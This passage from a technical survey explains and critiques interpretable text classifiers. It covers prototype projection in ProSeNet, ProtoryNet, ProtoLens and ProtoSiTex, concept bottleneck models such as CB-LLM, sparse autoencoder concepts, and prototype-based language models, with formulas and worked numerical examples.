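| Symptom | Measurement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different prototypes show the same texts | Number of unique texts among the five nearest to each prototype | Normalize distances, or penalize the closest pair of prototypes |
| A prototype's nearest texts have little in common | Original distance from the prototype to its nearest text, compared with typical distances between neighboring texts | Increase the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ on the original distances |
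| A few prototypes serve almost all texts | Number of texts for which each prototype is the nearest | Increase the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$, or delete unused prototypes |
| A prototype's nearest texts have mixed labels | Share of each label among its 20 nearest texts | Add a separation loss, or compare prototypes only with texts of their own label |
| All texts with the same label have nearly the same embedding | Average distance within a label divided by the distance between labels | Reduce the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$ or the cohesion loss, or freeze more layers |
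| The loss keeps falling but accuracy does not improve | Average length of the text embeddings after each pass | Cap the separation loss, or scale vectors to length 1 |
| The loss jumps around or does not fall | Each loss term plotted separately | Freeze all but the last layer, alternate the updates, or lower the learning rate |
| There are too many prototypes to read | Validation accuracy with 10, 20, 50 and 100 prototypes | Keep the smallest number that reaches nearly the best accuracy |

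## Giving prototypes readable text

Even a well-placed prototype is only a list of numbers. Li and colleagues used a decoder to turn their prototypes back into images, but a text decoder takes a lot of compute to train and may produce meaningless sequences. Most prototype-based text classifiers instead use projection, which matches each prototype to its nearest training text.

### Replacing the vector or only labeling it

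Projection has two forms that look the same on the screen. The first replaces the prototype's vector with the embedding of a training text. If $V$ is the set of training embeddings, the update is:

$$p_j \leftarrow \underset{v \in V}{\arg\min}\, \lVert v - p_j \rVert$$

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) applies this update every four passes through the data in its classifier, ProSeNet. The second form, which Das and colleagues use in PROTOTEX, leaves the vector unchanged and uses the nearest text only as a label.

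A label can mislead when the nearest text is far from the prototype. ProSeNet measures similarity as $\exp(-\lVert v - p_j \rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vector again has one entry for praise and one for complaint, and that a prototype for "negative" lies at (0.4, 2.2). The nearest training text, at (0.4, 3.0), is "we waited two hours and the food was inedible". A prototype for "positive" lies exactly on the text "great food" at (1.6, 0.4), and each prototype has a weight of 2 for its own class. The table shows the result for the soup review at (0.4, 1.2).

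| | Label only | Replace the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the negative prototype | (0.4, 2.2) | (0.4, 3.0) |
| Similarity of the soup review to it | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Logit for "negative" | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Logit for "positive" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "negative" | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Labeling a prototype with a text never changes a prediction, so it doesn't affect accuracy, but the resulting explanation is unreliable. With labeling alone, the interface would show a similarity of 0.37 between a mild complaint and a furious one, when the similarity between the two texts is really 0.04. Replacing the prototype's vector with the text's vector corrects the number but also changes the prediction to "positive". Replacement therefore has to happen during training, so that the rest of the network can adapt.

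A builder can tell the two forms apart by running the displayed text through the classifier and checking its similarity to the prototype. The similarity should be 1, but in the label-only case above it is 0.53.

Even a replaced vector goes out of date when training updates the encoder again. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) periodically project each prototype to the nearest training text with the same label, and keep the prototypes fixed on those texts for the last three training passes. The match is exact if the encoder no longer changes during those passes. When a user has edited a prototype's text, Ming and Qu keep the text fixed and recalculate its vector with the current encoder at every training step, so the two always match.

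The search for the nearest text should also use the classifier's own similarity measure, because the text nearest by ordinary distance may not be nearest by that measure. Fanconi and colleagues, for example, learn a weight for each entry of the embedding, so that similarity depends mainly on the entries that matter for the task. Their weighted cosine formula can be used as printed, but their formula for weighted Euclidean distance multiplies the entries of the two vectors when it should subtract them.

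### Whole texts

PROTOTEX and proto-lm compare whole texts, so a reader sees each training example in its full context. This works for single sentences, but a long text usually makes several points. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) describes a ten-sentence review that mentions a long wait, praises the food, complains about a rude waiter and concludes that the meal was not worth the money. If the classifier matches it to another review that also covers several topics, the reader can't tell which topic made the two similar.

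Highlighting words helps show why an input resembles a prototype. Proto-lm uses its token attention to highlight words in the input, while Fanconi and colleagues highlight words in both the input and the prototype's text. Their method removes ten words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal lowers the similarity most. It then highlights the smallest group of removed words that accounts for at least 75 percent of the total drop. The highlighted words in a prototype can therefore change from one input to the next, which is useful because two texts may resemble the same prototype for different reasons.

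This adds a post-hoc explanation to a self-explaining classifier, with the usual drawbacks of extra computation and unnatural shortened texts. The 75 percent figure also holds only if removing ten words erases the similarity completely, which is unlikely for a long review.

### ProSeNet and trimmed sequences

Each ProSeNet prototype also represents a pattern of a whole text, but Ming and Qu tested the model on restaurant reviews of fewer than 25 words and shortened the prototypes further. Its encoder is an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order and updates a memory vector after each one. The head has only non-negative weights, so a prototype can add to a label's score but never subtract from it. This avoids the confusing case in the squared-distance example, where the model chose a label because the text was far from the other label's prototype.

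Ming and Qu illustrate the explanation with the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". The classifier labels it negative because of two prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

If no other prototype contributed, the logit would be 1.78 and the probability of "negative" would be 0.86. The first prototype captures the contrast between food and service, including its order, which an additive model of single words and pairs could not easily represent.

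Prototypes taken from real reviews contain irrelevant words, so ProSeNet can also project a prototype onto part of a text. A 25-word review has over 33 million subsequences, too many to encode. Ming and Qu start with the three training texts nearest to the prototype, delete one word from each in every possible way, and keep the three results closest to the prototype. Repeating this takes fewer than 1,000 evaluations per prototype for 25-word texts. The embedding of the closest subsequence then replaces the prototype's vector, so the displayed words are exactly what the classifier uses.

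Trimming reduced the average length of a prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words without a significant change in accuracy. The printed formula has no penalty for length, so a builder who wants shorter prototypes could add one. But a shorter prototype isn't always more readable. One trimmed prototype is "pizza is good but wo n't slow not", which makes sense only next to the original review.

On these short reviews, ProSeNet reached 95.5 percent accuracy with two labels, compared with 95.6 percent for an ordinary LSTM.

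### One prototype per sentence

Hong and colleagues address longer texts with ProtoryNet, which gives each sentence its own prototype. A pretrained transformer encodes sentence $t$ as a vector $e_t$, and the prototype layer calculates its similarity to each prototype $p_k$:

$$s_{t,k} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e_t - p_k \rVert}{10}\right)$$

The layer keeps only the highest similarity for each sentence and sets the others to zero. An LSTM then predicts the label from the resulting sequence. Keeping one prototype per sentence instead of all of them lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on six datasets.

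This design needs few prototypes. Hong and colleagues started with 200, removed those that rarely matched a sentence, and retrained the later layers. Depending on the dataset, 7 to 23 prototypes were enough to keep the original accuracy. The classifier for Yelp restaurant reviews used 15, which fit on half a page. The table shows one negative review. The score is the classifier's output when the prototype is the entire input, from 0 for negative to 1 for positive.

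| Sentence in the review | Nearest prototype | Score of the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| I used to LOVE this place | I love this place | 0.972 |
| But the service was TERRIBLE | Food was terrible | 0.011 |
| The woman was so slow and put her FINGER in my food | They finally brought my food out and left it… | 0.027 |
| I won't be coming back | I won't be going back | 0.011 |

Hong and colleagues call the sequence of prototypes a trajectory and plot the scores as a line, which here starts high and then drops. The line shows where the tone changes, which a single text-level prototype could not do.

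The matches are rough. "I used to love this place" is a complaint, and the second sentence is about service, not food. In another review, a customer calls a restaurant pricey but well worth it, and the nearest prototype is a complaint about prices with a score of 0.028. These mismatches affect the decision as well as the display, because the LSTM receives only which prototype was chosen and one similarity value for each sentence. It can distinguish "love" from "used to love" only through that similarity, which changes slowly with distance. The similarity is still 0.90 at a distance of 1, so a high value does not show that a sentence and its prototype mean the same thing.

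The LSTM is the new opaque part of the model. The scores in the plot describe each prototype on its own and don't show how much each sentence contributed to the label. Hong and colleagues replaced the LSTM with simpler models that used the scores of the first ten sentences. On Yelp, a decision tree reached 92.3 percent and logistic regression 82.5 percent, compared with 96.2 percent for the LSTM. They conclude that the LSTM is necessary, but the comparison is uneven because the simpler models received only the scores, while the LSTM's input also identified which prototype each sentence had matched. A logistic regression on the prototypes themselves might do better, and its weights would be readable.

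ProtoryNet is also ambiguous about when the prototypes are projected. In the text, projection happens every ten passes during training, but in the published algorithm it happens only once, after training ends. In the second version, the sentences are only labels, so anyone reusing the code should run the check described above.

### Phrases in a convolutional network

Sentences can still mix topics, as the soup review does. In *Prototypical Convolutional Neural Network for a Phrase-Based Explanation of Sentiment Classification*, Pluciński, Lango and Stefanowski (2021) compare phrases from the input with phrases from the training set. They report accuracy similar to that of ordinary convolutional networks, and better results when training adjusts the number of prototypes than when it is fixed in advance.

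A convolutional layer calculates each output from a short window of neighboring words. If it works on fixed word vectors, the vector for "service was slow" contains nothing from the rest of the review. This avoids the problem with SelfExplain's phrase vectors, which include information from outside the phrase. But the layer can't use that context when it matters, for example to recognize sarcasm, and a pretrained transformer usually gives better representations.

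### How ProtoLens finds a phrase for each prototype

ProtoLens combines a transformer with phrases of variable length. For every prototype, it finds the best-fitting part of the text, encodes that part separately, and measures its similarity to the prototype. Wei and Zhu do this in five steps.

A sliding window divides the text into $T$ overlapping n-grams. The encoder turns each n-gram separately into a vector $e_t$, and the model calculates the cosine similarity between $e_t$ and prototype $p_k$. Of the window sizes tested, from one to nine words, five words gave the best accuracy.

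**2. Gaussian mixture.** A small neural network converts the $T$ similarities for a prototype into a hidden vector $h$, and from this into several bell curves over the positions in the text. Curve $m$ has a center $\mu_m$, a width $\rho_m$ and a mixture weight $\pi_m$:

$$\mu_m = T\,\sigma(a_m \cdot h + b_m), \qquad \rho_m = \exp(a'_m \cdot h + b'_m), \qquad \pi_m = \nu_m \prod_{l<m}(1 - \nu_l)$$

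Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the $a$ and $b$ terms are learned, and each $\nu_m$ is another output between 0 and 1. The weights are like pieces broken off a stick. The first curve gets a share $\nu_1$, the second gets a share $\nu_2$ of what is left, and so on. This is meant to let the model use as many curves as a text needs.

**3. Span.** A center and a width define a soft mask over the positions $x$, where the constant $R$ sets how gradually the mask fades:

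$$m(x) = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{R + \rho - |x - \mu|}{R},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

In the soup review, the eighth word is the "was" in "the service was slow". With a center of 8, a width of 1 and $R = 2$, the mask is 1 for "service was slow", 0.5 for the preceding "the", and 0 for everything else.

**4. Re-encoding.** The model multiplies the input by the mask and runs the encoder again. This gives a vector $z_k$ that represents the selected phrase with little or no influence from the rest of the text.

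**5. Classification.** The model calculates the cosine similarity between $z_k$ and $p_k$ for every prototype, normalizes the results, and passes them to a logistic regression with one weight per prototype.

Each prototype links a phrase in the input to a group of training sentences and a number that contributes to the logit. The local and global explanations therefore come from the same calculation, which, unlike SelfExplain's explanation layers, is part of how the model reaches its prediction.

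The 2024 paper doesn't specify which curve determines the span when there are several. In the 2025 version, Wei and Zhu choose the one with the highest mixture weight and cut out the text from $\mu - \rho$ to $\mu + \rho$. This hard cut shows the reader exactly the words that the encoder receives. However, cutting at whole words blocks the gradient, so the classification loss can no longer train the span's position directly. The soft mask avoids this but may give some words partial weight, which an interface can't easily display.

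The formula for training the mixture has a more serious problem in both versions. The centers are positions in the text and can be as large as $T$, but the loss evaluates the curves at the cosine similarities, which never exceed 1. Taken literally, the formula pulls every span towards the beginning of the text. The released code may avoid this, for example by fitting the curves to positions and weighting each position by its similarity. Anyone who implements ProtoLens from the paper should check that spans from the middle and end of a text appear in the explanations.

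### Aligning prototypes with training sentences

ProtoLens uses a gradual form of projection. Before alignment, the model encodes all sentences in the training data, groups them with k-means clustering, and keeps the 50 sentences closest to each cluster's center as candidates. This excludes unusual sentences that would make poor examples. For each prototype $p$, it then finds the three most similar candidates and averages their embeddings to get a target $c$. If $d$ is the distance to the target and $u$ is the direction towards it, the update is:

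$$p' = \omega\,(p + \tau u) + (1 - \omega)\,c, \qquad \omega = \sigma\big(\gamma(d - \tau)\big)$$

The constant $\tau$ limits how far a prototype can move in one step, and $\gamma$ controls how sharp this limit is. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a large $\gamma$, a prototype at a distance of 2 moves 0.5 towards the target, while one at a distance of 0.3 moves almost all the way. Distant prototypes therefore move gradually, which gives the other parts of the model time to adapt. Removing the alignment, which makes the prototypes readable, lowered accuracy on all five datasets tested, by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

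An aligned prototype lies at the average of three sentence embeddings, so it does not match any of them exactly, but it can still be close to all three. If three embeddings of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to each other, each has a similarity of 0.86 to their average. The three sentences also let the reader work out the common theme. But if a prototype is still far from this average when training stops, the sentences are only a label for it, so an interface should show the remaining distance.

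### A ProtoLens prediction worked through

Wei and Zhu show how the model classifies a favorable IMDb review of the crime comedy *Welcome to Collinwood*. They list the three most similar prototypes. The last column is the product of the printed similarity and weight.

| Phrase in the review | Theme of the prototype's sentences | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highly entertaining flick | entertaining films | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
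| crime comedy that's often very funny | funny scenes | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.14 |
| some great actors playing these characters | good acting | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.68 |
| Total | | | | 1.51 |

A logit of 1.51 would give "positive" a probability of 0.82. Entertainment accounts for about 46 percent of the total, acting for about 45 percent, and comedy for only 9 percent, although the comedy phrase is a clear compliment.

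These products are only a rough guide because of the normalization step, which divides each similarity by the root mean square of the similarities to all prototypes and usually multiplies it by a learned factor. After the division alone, at least one value would have an absolute value of at least 1, so the printed similarities are probably the cosines before normalization. If their root mean square were 0.5, the division would double all three products and raise the probability to 0.95. Learned factors could also change the prototypes' relative shares.

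The list leaves out the other prototypes and the intercept of the logistic regression, which also affect the prediction. A prototype about dull scripts with a similarity of 0.3 and a weight of −0.9 would subtract 0.27, twice as much as the comedy prototype adds. An interface should therefore select prototypes by the size of their contribution, not by similarity. Readers can't recover the missing prototypes from the paper's separate list of ten IMDb prototypes, because its texts and weights differ from those in the example. The two probably come from different training runs.

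The extracted phrases are not always convincing reasons. For a negative review of a disaster film, ProtoLens selects "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" and matches it to sentences by people who had to force themselves to keep watching. On its own, the phrase could also be praise. With a similarity of 0.676 and a weight of −0.809, the match subtracts about 0.55 from the logit before normalization.

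Phrase-level detail also requires more computation. For a 200-word review and 40 prototypes, the encoder must process 196 five-word windows and 40 masked versions of the text, while an ordinary classifier needs one pass. The network that chooses the spans is the main new opaque part apart from the encoder, since the explanation shows which phrase it chose but not why it did not choose the others.

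### ProtoSiTex and texts with several labels

ProtoSiTex, by Nareti and colleagues, predicts all the labels that apply to a text, such as room, food and location for a hotel review that covers all three. It splits each sentence into subsentences at punctuation marks such as commas and semicolons, then encodes each subsentence with the pretrained transformer RoBERTa-Large. This is simpler than searching for spans, but it depends on the writer's punctuation. The soup review has no comma, so it would remain in one piece.

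The model classifies a review in three steps. First, every prototype collects information from all the subsentences through attention, and a small network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 for each label. Second, each subsentence takes over the label scores of the prototype to which it has the highest cosine similarity. Third, the model adds up the scores within each sentence and then across sentences, limiting every sum to 1. If $j(i)$ is the nearest prototype to subsentence $i$ and $g_{j,c}$ is that prototype's score for label $c$, the score of a sentence is:

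$$\hat{y}_c = \min\Big(1,\ \sum_{i \in \text{sentence}} g_{j(i),\,c}\Big)$$

Nareti and colleagues intend the limited sum as a smooth version of "at least one part has this label", but it also adds up weak evidence. Reviews in their hotel dataset average nine sentences. If each of nine sentences scores 0.06 for "Food", the review scores 0.54 and would pass a threshold of 0.5, although no sentence is about food. Once a sum exceeds 1, the limit also blocks the gradient, so the loss on the whole review can't correct a false label.

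Training alternates between 10 clustering steps, which update the prototypes while the classification layers stay fixed, and 100 classification steps, which do the reverse. The clustering loss draws prototypes and subsentences together, keeps the prototypes apart, and includes the classification loss with a small weight, so clustering also uses labels. In the best setting, the term that pulls prototypes and subsentences together had a weight of 0.01, while the terms for sparsity and diversity had 0.98.

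The supervision is hierarchical, with separate losses for the labels of prototypes, sentences and whole reviews. A prototype's correct labels are those of all the subsentences assigned to it, so they change during training as the assignments change. The method works best with labeled subsentences, so Nareti and colleagues had ten trained annotators mark the relevant passages in 3,002 hotel reviews for eight aspects. Without such annotations, a builder can set the weights of the prototype and sentence losses to zero and train on the labels of whole texts.

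ProtoSiTex does not replace its prototype vectors, so the prototypes' texts are labels in the sense of the earlier example. It finds the subsentences closest to each prototype, and Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro summarizes their common theme. A summary is quicker to read than a list of subsentences, but it may describe a theme that only some of them share, so users should be able to see the originals.

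The link from phrase to label is also weaker than it appears in the explanation. An explanation might connect "the pool was cold" to a prototype about facilities, and that prototype to the label "Room & Amenities". Cosine similarity determines which prototype the reader sees, but the prototype's label scores come from attention over the whole review, so they can change from one review to the next and may depend on a different subsentence. Nareti and colleagues call the model "semi-interpretable" for related reasons, saying that people cannot follow its attention, embeddings or aggregation.

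On the hotel reviews, ProtoSiTex almost matched an ordinary RoBERTa-Large classifier, and it did slightly better on the two other datasets:

| Measure (percent) | ProtoSiTex | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, F1 averaged over labels | 87.22 | 87.23 |
| Hotel reviews, balanced accuracy | 83.68 | 84.59 |
| IMDb, accuracy | 96.57 | 96.34 |
| Emotions in tweets, accuracy | 84.17 | 83.18 |

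Its lead over earlier prototype models looks much larger on the hotel reviews, where the best of them, PROTOTEX, had an F1 score of 77.24. However, ProSeNet and ProtoLens probably failed to adapt to this task. They have identical results on all three reported measures, including a balanced accuracy of exactly 50 percent, which a model gets if it assigns the same labels to every review.

Some of ProtoSiTex's errors come from its choice of text unit. It labels "Spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls" as about the room but misses the location, because the phrase has no internal punctuation and so all of it goes to a single prototype. In the tweet "i love ur angry comments", the word "angry" dominates and the model predicts anger.

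### Choosing the unit

Text length is a good starting point for choosing a unit. Hong and colleagues compared ProSeNet with a version of ProtoryNet with a frozen encoder. On reviews of 25 words or more, ProtoryNet was more accurate on five of six datasets, by 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points. On shorter reviews, ProSeNet was more accurate on three datasets, by 6.5 to 12.4 points, and the two tied on two others. This makes sense because a one-sentence review reaches ProtoryNet's LSTM as a single prototype and a single similarity.

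Whole-text prototypes with replaced vectors are the simplest choice for short messages, and their explanations are the easiest to verify. Sentence prototypes suit longer texts in which each sentence makes one point. Phrase prototypes are worth the added complexity when praise and complaint often appear in the same sentence, or when users need to know which part of a text supports which label.

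## Using named concepts or a prototype-based language model instead

A concept bottleneck model classifies text using concepts that are named before training. The builder lists concepts such as "slow service" and "tasty food", the model scores each text on each concept, and the classification head computes the label from those scores alone. A user who disagrees with a score can change it and see whether the label changes. With prototypes, someone has to work out what each one means after training by reading the texts near it. Phrase scores are readable at once, but they don't show that "slow service" and "we waited an hour" describe the same problem, whereas a single concept can cover both wordings.

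Other alternatives extract similar units from a classifier that already exists, or build readable components into a language model during pretraining.

### Concept bottlenecks for text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, introduce a design called CB-LLM. Its classification version uses an encoder such as RoBERTa-base, and the builder trains it in five steps:

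1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each label. This gave 208 concepts for SST-2 and 476 for DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 categories.
2. Score every training text on every concept by the inner product of their vectors from a ready-made sentence encoder.
3. Correct the scores with the text's true label. Negative scores become zero, and so do the scores of all concepts that ChatGPT listed for other labels.
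4. Train the encoder and a concept layer to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. Replace negative outputs of the concept layer with zero, and train a linear head on the result, with a penalty that favors few nonzero weights.

Each concept's contribution to a logit is its score multiplied by its weight. Step 2 took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets. Having a language model judge every concept in every DBpedia text would take 267 million queries. *Concept Layers* (2025) objects that CB-LLM depends on an external language model for its concepts and is specific to one task.

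The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary classifier. The last row shows a bottleneck for which the language model Llama 3 labeled concepts in only 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Accuracy (percent) | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa-base | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| CB-LLM | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| CB-LLM without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
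| Concepts labeled by Llama 3 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |

CB-LLM matches the ordinary classifier only with step 3. Without it, CB-LLM does worse on three of the four datasets than the bottleneck with 1,000 labeled texts.

### Leakage

Leakage means that a concept score carries information its name does not cover. Step 3 encourages this, as the soup review shows. Suppose its correct label is "negative" and the sentence encoder gives these invented scores:

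| Concept | Listed for | Score from step 2 | Target after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow service | negative | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| overpriced | negative | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| tasty food | positive | 0.5 | 0 |
| friendly staff | positive | 0.1 | 0 |

The review praises the soup, but the target for "tasty food" is zero. It doesn't mention prices, but "overpriced" keeps its score. If the label were "positive", the same text would have targets of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.1. To reproduce these targets, the concept layer has to predict the label first. Its score for "tasty food" then means something like "tasty food, in a review that is positive overall", and the head can recover the label by checking which group of concepts is active.

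Step 3 raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Some of this may come from better concept scores, but leakage could produce the same gain. A builder can check for leakage by replacing the concepts with irrelevant ones, such as "wooden chairs", assigning them to labels at random, and repeating steps 2 to 5. If accuracy hardly drops, it doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

An experiment on Yelp reviews also suggests leakage. When Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the trained classifier, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model found a clear statement that something was overpriced in 2,162 of them, or 79 percent. In the other 564, the label had depended on the "overpriced" score even though the separate model found no clear complaint about prices. That model probably made some mistakes, but leakage would also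 produce cases like these.

A model can also score its concepts accurately but bypass them when it generates text. The version of CB-LLM that generates text has unnamed neurons next to the concept layer, because a short list of concepts can't determine every word. To keep concept information out of these neurons, CB-LLM trains a small classifier to recover the concepts from them and trains the neurons to prevent this. Without this step, the concept scores on DBpedia were just as accurate, at 99 percent, but setting a concept to a high value produced text on the intended topic only 21 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent with the step.

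### Discovering concepts during training

A fixed list of concepts can miss useful signals, such as the word "but" in the soup review. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, which learns its concepts from texts that have only class labels.

ECO-Concept has 20 learned concept vectors. It compares each token vector with all of them and divides the token among the concepts with a softmax. If $A_{ml}$ is the share of token $l$ that goes to concept $m$, the concept scores and logits are:

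$$t_m = \sum_l A_{ml}, \qquad z_c = \sum_m W_{cm}\, t_m$$

The head receives only the 20 totals, so each logit splits exactly into one contribution per concept, and each concept's contribution into one per token. As with SelfExplain, the token vectors also contain information from the surrounding words.

Since each token's shares add up to 1, the 20 scores add up to the number of tokens. The classifier is therefore more confident about longer texts. Doubling a review's length while keeping the same mix of concepts raises a lead of 0.8 logits for "negative" to 1.6, and the probability of "negative" from 0.69 to 0.83. Dividing the scores by the number of tokens avoids this.

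A second training stage uses feedback from language models to make the concepts readable. GPT-4o summarizes each concept from the ten texts in which it is strongest. GPT-4o-mini then uses the summary to highlight matching words in other texts. A new loss term penalizes the difference between these highlights and the classifier's token shares, with more weight on concepts that matter more for the label. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, the loss pushes its shares towards zero.

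Anyone implementing the design should check the loss term meant to keep concepts apart. The published formula already has a minus sign and the published weight is −0.01, so the two negatives cancel and the term draws concepts together. The first version of ProtoLens had the same kind of error.

On seven datasets, ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. Its accuracy was 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points higher than SelfExplain's and 0.2 to 8.7 points higher than PROTOTEX's. People also found its concepts more coherent, correctly picking the odd one out of four examples 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 75 percent for PROTOTEX. However, only 60 to 85 percent of ECO-Concept's 20 concepts had a clear meaning, and the other three to eight still affect the label.

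### Weights that depend on the text

A concept can matter more in one text than in another. Side effects usually count against a drug, but less so if the reviewer adds that most other drugs cause them too. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, therefore let a neural network choose the weights for each text. Their model, LICEM, has the same additive form as the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola:

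$$z_c = \sum_j w_{cj}(x)\, s_j(x) + b_c(x)$$

Here $s_j(x)$ is the score for concept $j$. In the version that needs no concept annotation, the language model Mixtral 8x7B outputs yes or no for whether the text contains each concept. It also produces a text embedding, which small networks use to compute the weights and the bias. Mixtral needs no fine-tuning, but it is slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier.

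LICEM recovers much of the accuracy that a fixed linear head loses. The table compares an ordinary classifier on Mixtral's text embedding with heads that all use the same yes-or-no answers.

| Accuracy (percent) | IMDb, 2 labels | Banking-77, 77 labels | CLINC-OOS, 151 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 86.9 | 91.8 | 85.1 |
| LICEM | 88.4 | 89.3 | 76.9 |
| Fixed linear head on the concepts | 85.0 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
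| Decision tree on the concepts | 86.1 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

On Banking-77, a set of questions from bank customers, neither the linear head nor the decision tree reached 9 percent, so the answers alone must contain too little information to tell 77 labels apart. LICEM's other 81 points come from the weights and the bias, which depend on the full text embedding. Its explanation is an exact sum, but on this task the networks that set the terms of that sum do most of the classification.

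De Santis and colleagues argue that LICEM should suffer less from leakage because changing a concept strongly affects its predictions. Their evidence comes from three datasets with two to four annotated concepts and few labels, where the concepts cover more of the task. For a new task, a builder should also train a fixed head on the same concept scores and compare its accuracy with LICEM's. A large gap means the concept list is incomplete.

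### Sparse autoencoder features

A builder who can't change a trained classifier can still look for concepts inside it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden vector $h$ as a combination of a few learned directions, called features:

$$a = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\, a + b_{dec}$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. The features have no names, so people interpret each one from the texts that activate it most, much as they interpret prototypes.

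*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method in ClassifSAE. It adds a small classifier trained to reproduce the original model's labels from a subset of the features, which concentrates the relevant features in that subset. A penalty also discourages features from activating on more than 10 percent of texts.

They compared five ways of extracting 20 concepts from seven models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on four datasets. These are averages over the seven models:

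| Method | Same label from the reconstruction (percent) | Labels changed by removing an active concept (percent) | Similarity of activating texts | Texts that activate a concept (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 98.2 | 3.1 | 0.02 | 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8 | 3.4 | 0.28 | 32 |
| HI-Concept | 99.2 | 21.0 | 0.12 | 51 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 94.9 | 6.9 | 0.19 | 30 |
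| ClassifSAE | 96.9 | 13.4 | 0.41 | 9 |

HI-Concept finds the concepts with the most influence on the label, and its training directly rewards that influence. ClassifSAE finds the most coherent concepts, measured by the average similarity between texts that share a concept, adjusted for each dataset. This measure favors rare concepts, because a concept that half of all texts activate must cover very different texts. Part of ClassifSAE's lead in coherence may therefore come from its limit on activation. On the largest model, ClassifSAE trained in 14 minutes, compared with 84 for HI-Concept.

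ClassifSAE is a post-hoc method, but it can become part of the classifier. If a builder permanently replaces $h$ with $\hat h$, the label depends only on the 20 features. The replacement changes about 3 percent of labels on average.

### Prototype Language Models

Some language models have readable components from the start of pretraining. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, introduce one called PRISM, which represents its final hidden vector $h$ as a mixture of prototypes plus a remainder $r$:

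$$h = \sum_{i \in \text{active}} a_i\, p_i + r, \qquad z = Wh = \sum_{i \in \text{active}} a_i\, (W p_i) + W r$$

The activation $a_i$ is the cosine similarity between $h$ and prototype $p_i$, with negative values set to zero. In the largest model, only the 32 most similar of 16,384 prototypes are active at a time. The vector $W p_i$ gives the prototype's effect on the logit of every next token. This vector is the same in every text, so people only need to inspect it once. One prototype is active in contexts like "aims to build a sense of" and makes "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership" more likely.

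PRISM could classify a review by comparing the logits of "negative" and "positive" as the next word. If a prototype's fixed effect favors "negative" by 1.5 and its activation is 0.4, the prototype adds 0.6 to the margin for "negative".

PRISM splits $h$ exactly into a prototype part and a remainder by defining the remainder as whatever the prototypes leave out. But it fails the deletion test, because after training an engineer could delete all the prototypes, calculate $Wh$ directly and get the same output. The prototypes are informative because training keeps the remainder small. In a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, removing the remainder raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.64, while removing the prototype part raised it by 8.08.

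Ley and colleagues trained prototype-based language models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. With equal training on web text, the three smaller models scored 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points below ordinary models on average over seven benchmarks, and the largest scored the same. On a second dataset, the largest model was 2.4 points behind and caught up only after five times as much training. The prototypes add 1.7 percent to the largest model's parameters and slow its training by about 3 percent.

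They also changed the model's behavior through its prototypes. They flagged 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and subtracted five times each one's contribution, which reverses its effect rather than just removing it. This reduced the average sexual-content rating of generated text from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, without lowering text quality.

The benchmarks are multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that the model answers without task-specific training, so they don't show how PRISM would perform as a trained text classifier. Adding the prototypes to a pretrained model works less well than training everything together. In the children's-story experiment, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest token vector was at most 0.47 with a pretrained model, compared with 0.99 with joint training.

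### The Prototype Transformer

The Prototype Transformer uses prototypes throughout the network. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replace the attention in every layer with 32 channels, each with its own prototype $P_k$. A token writes information to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later tokens read from the channels in a similar way. What channel $k$ holds at position $i$ is a weighted average of earlier tokens:

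$$m_{i,k} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, g_k(x_j)\, V x_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, g_k(x_j)}$$

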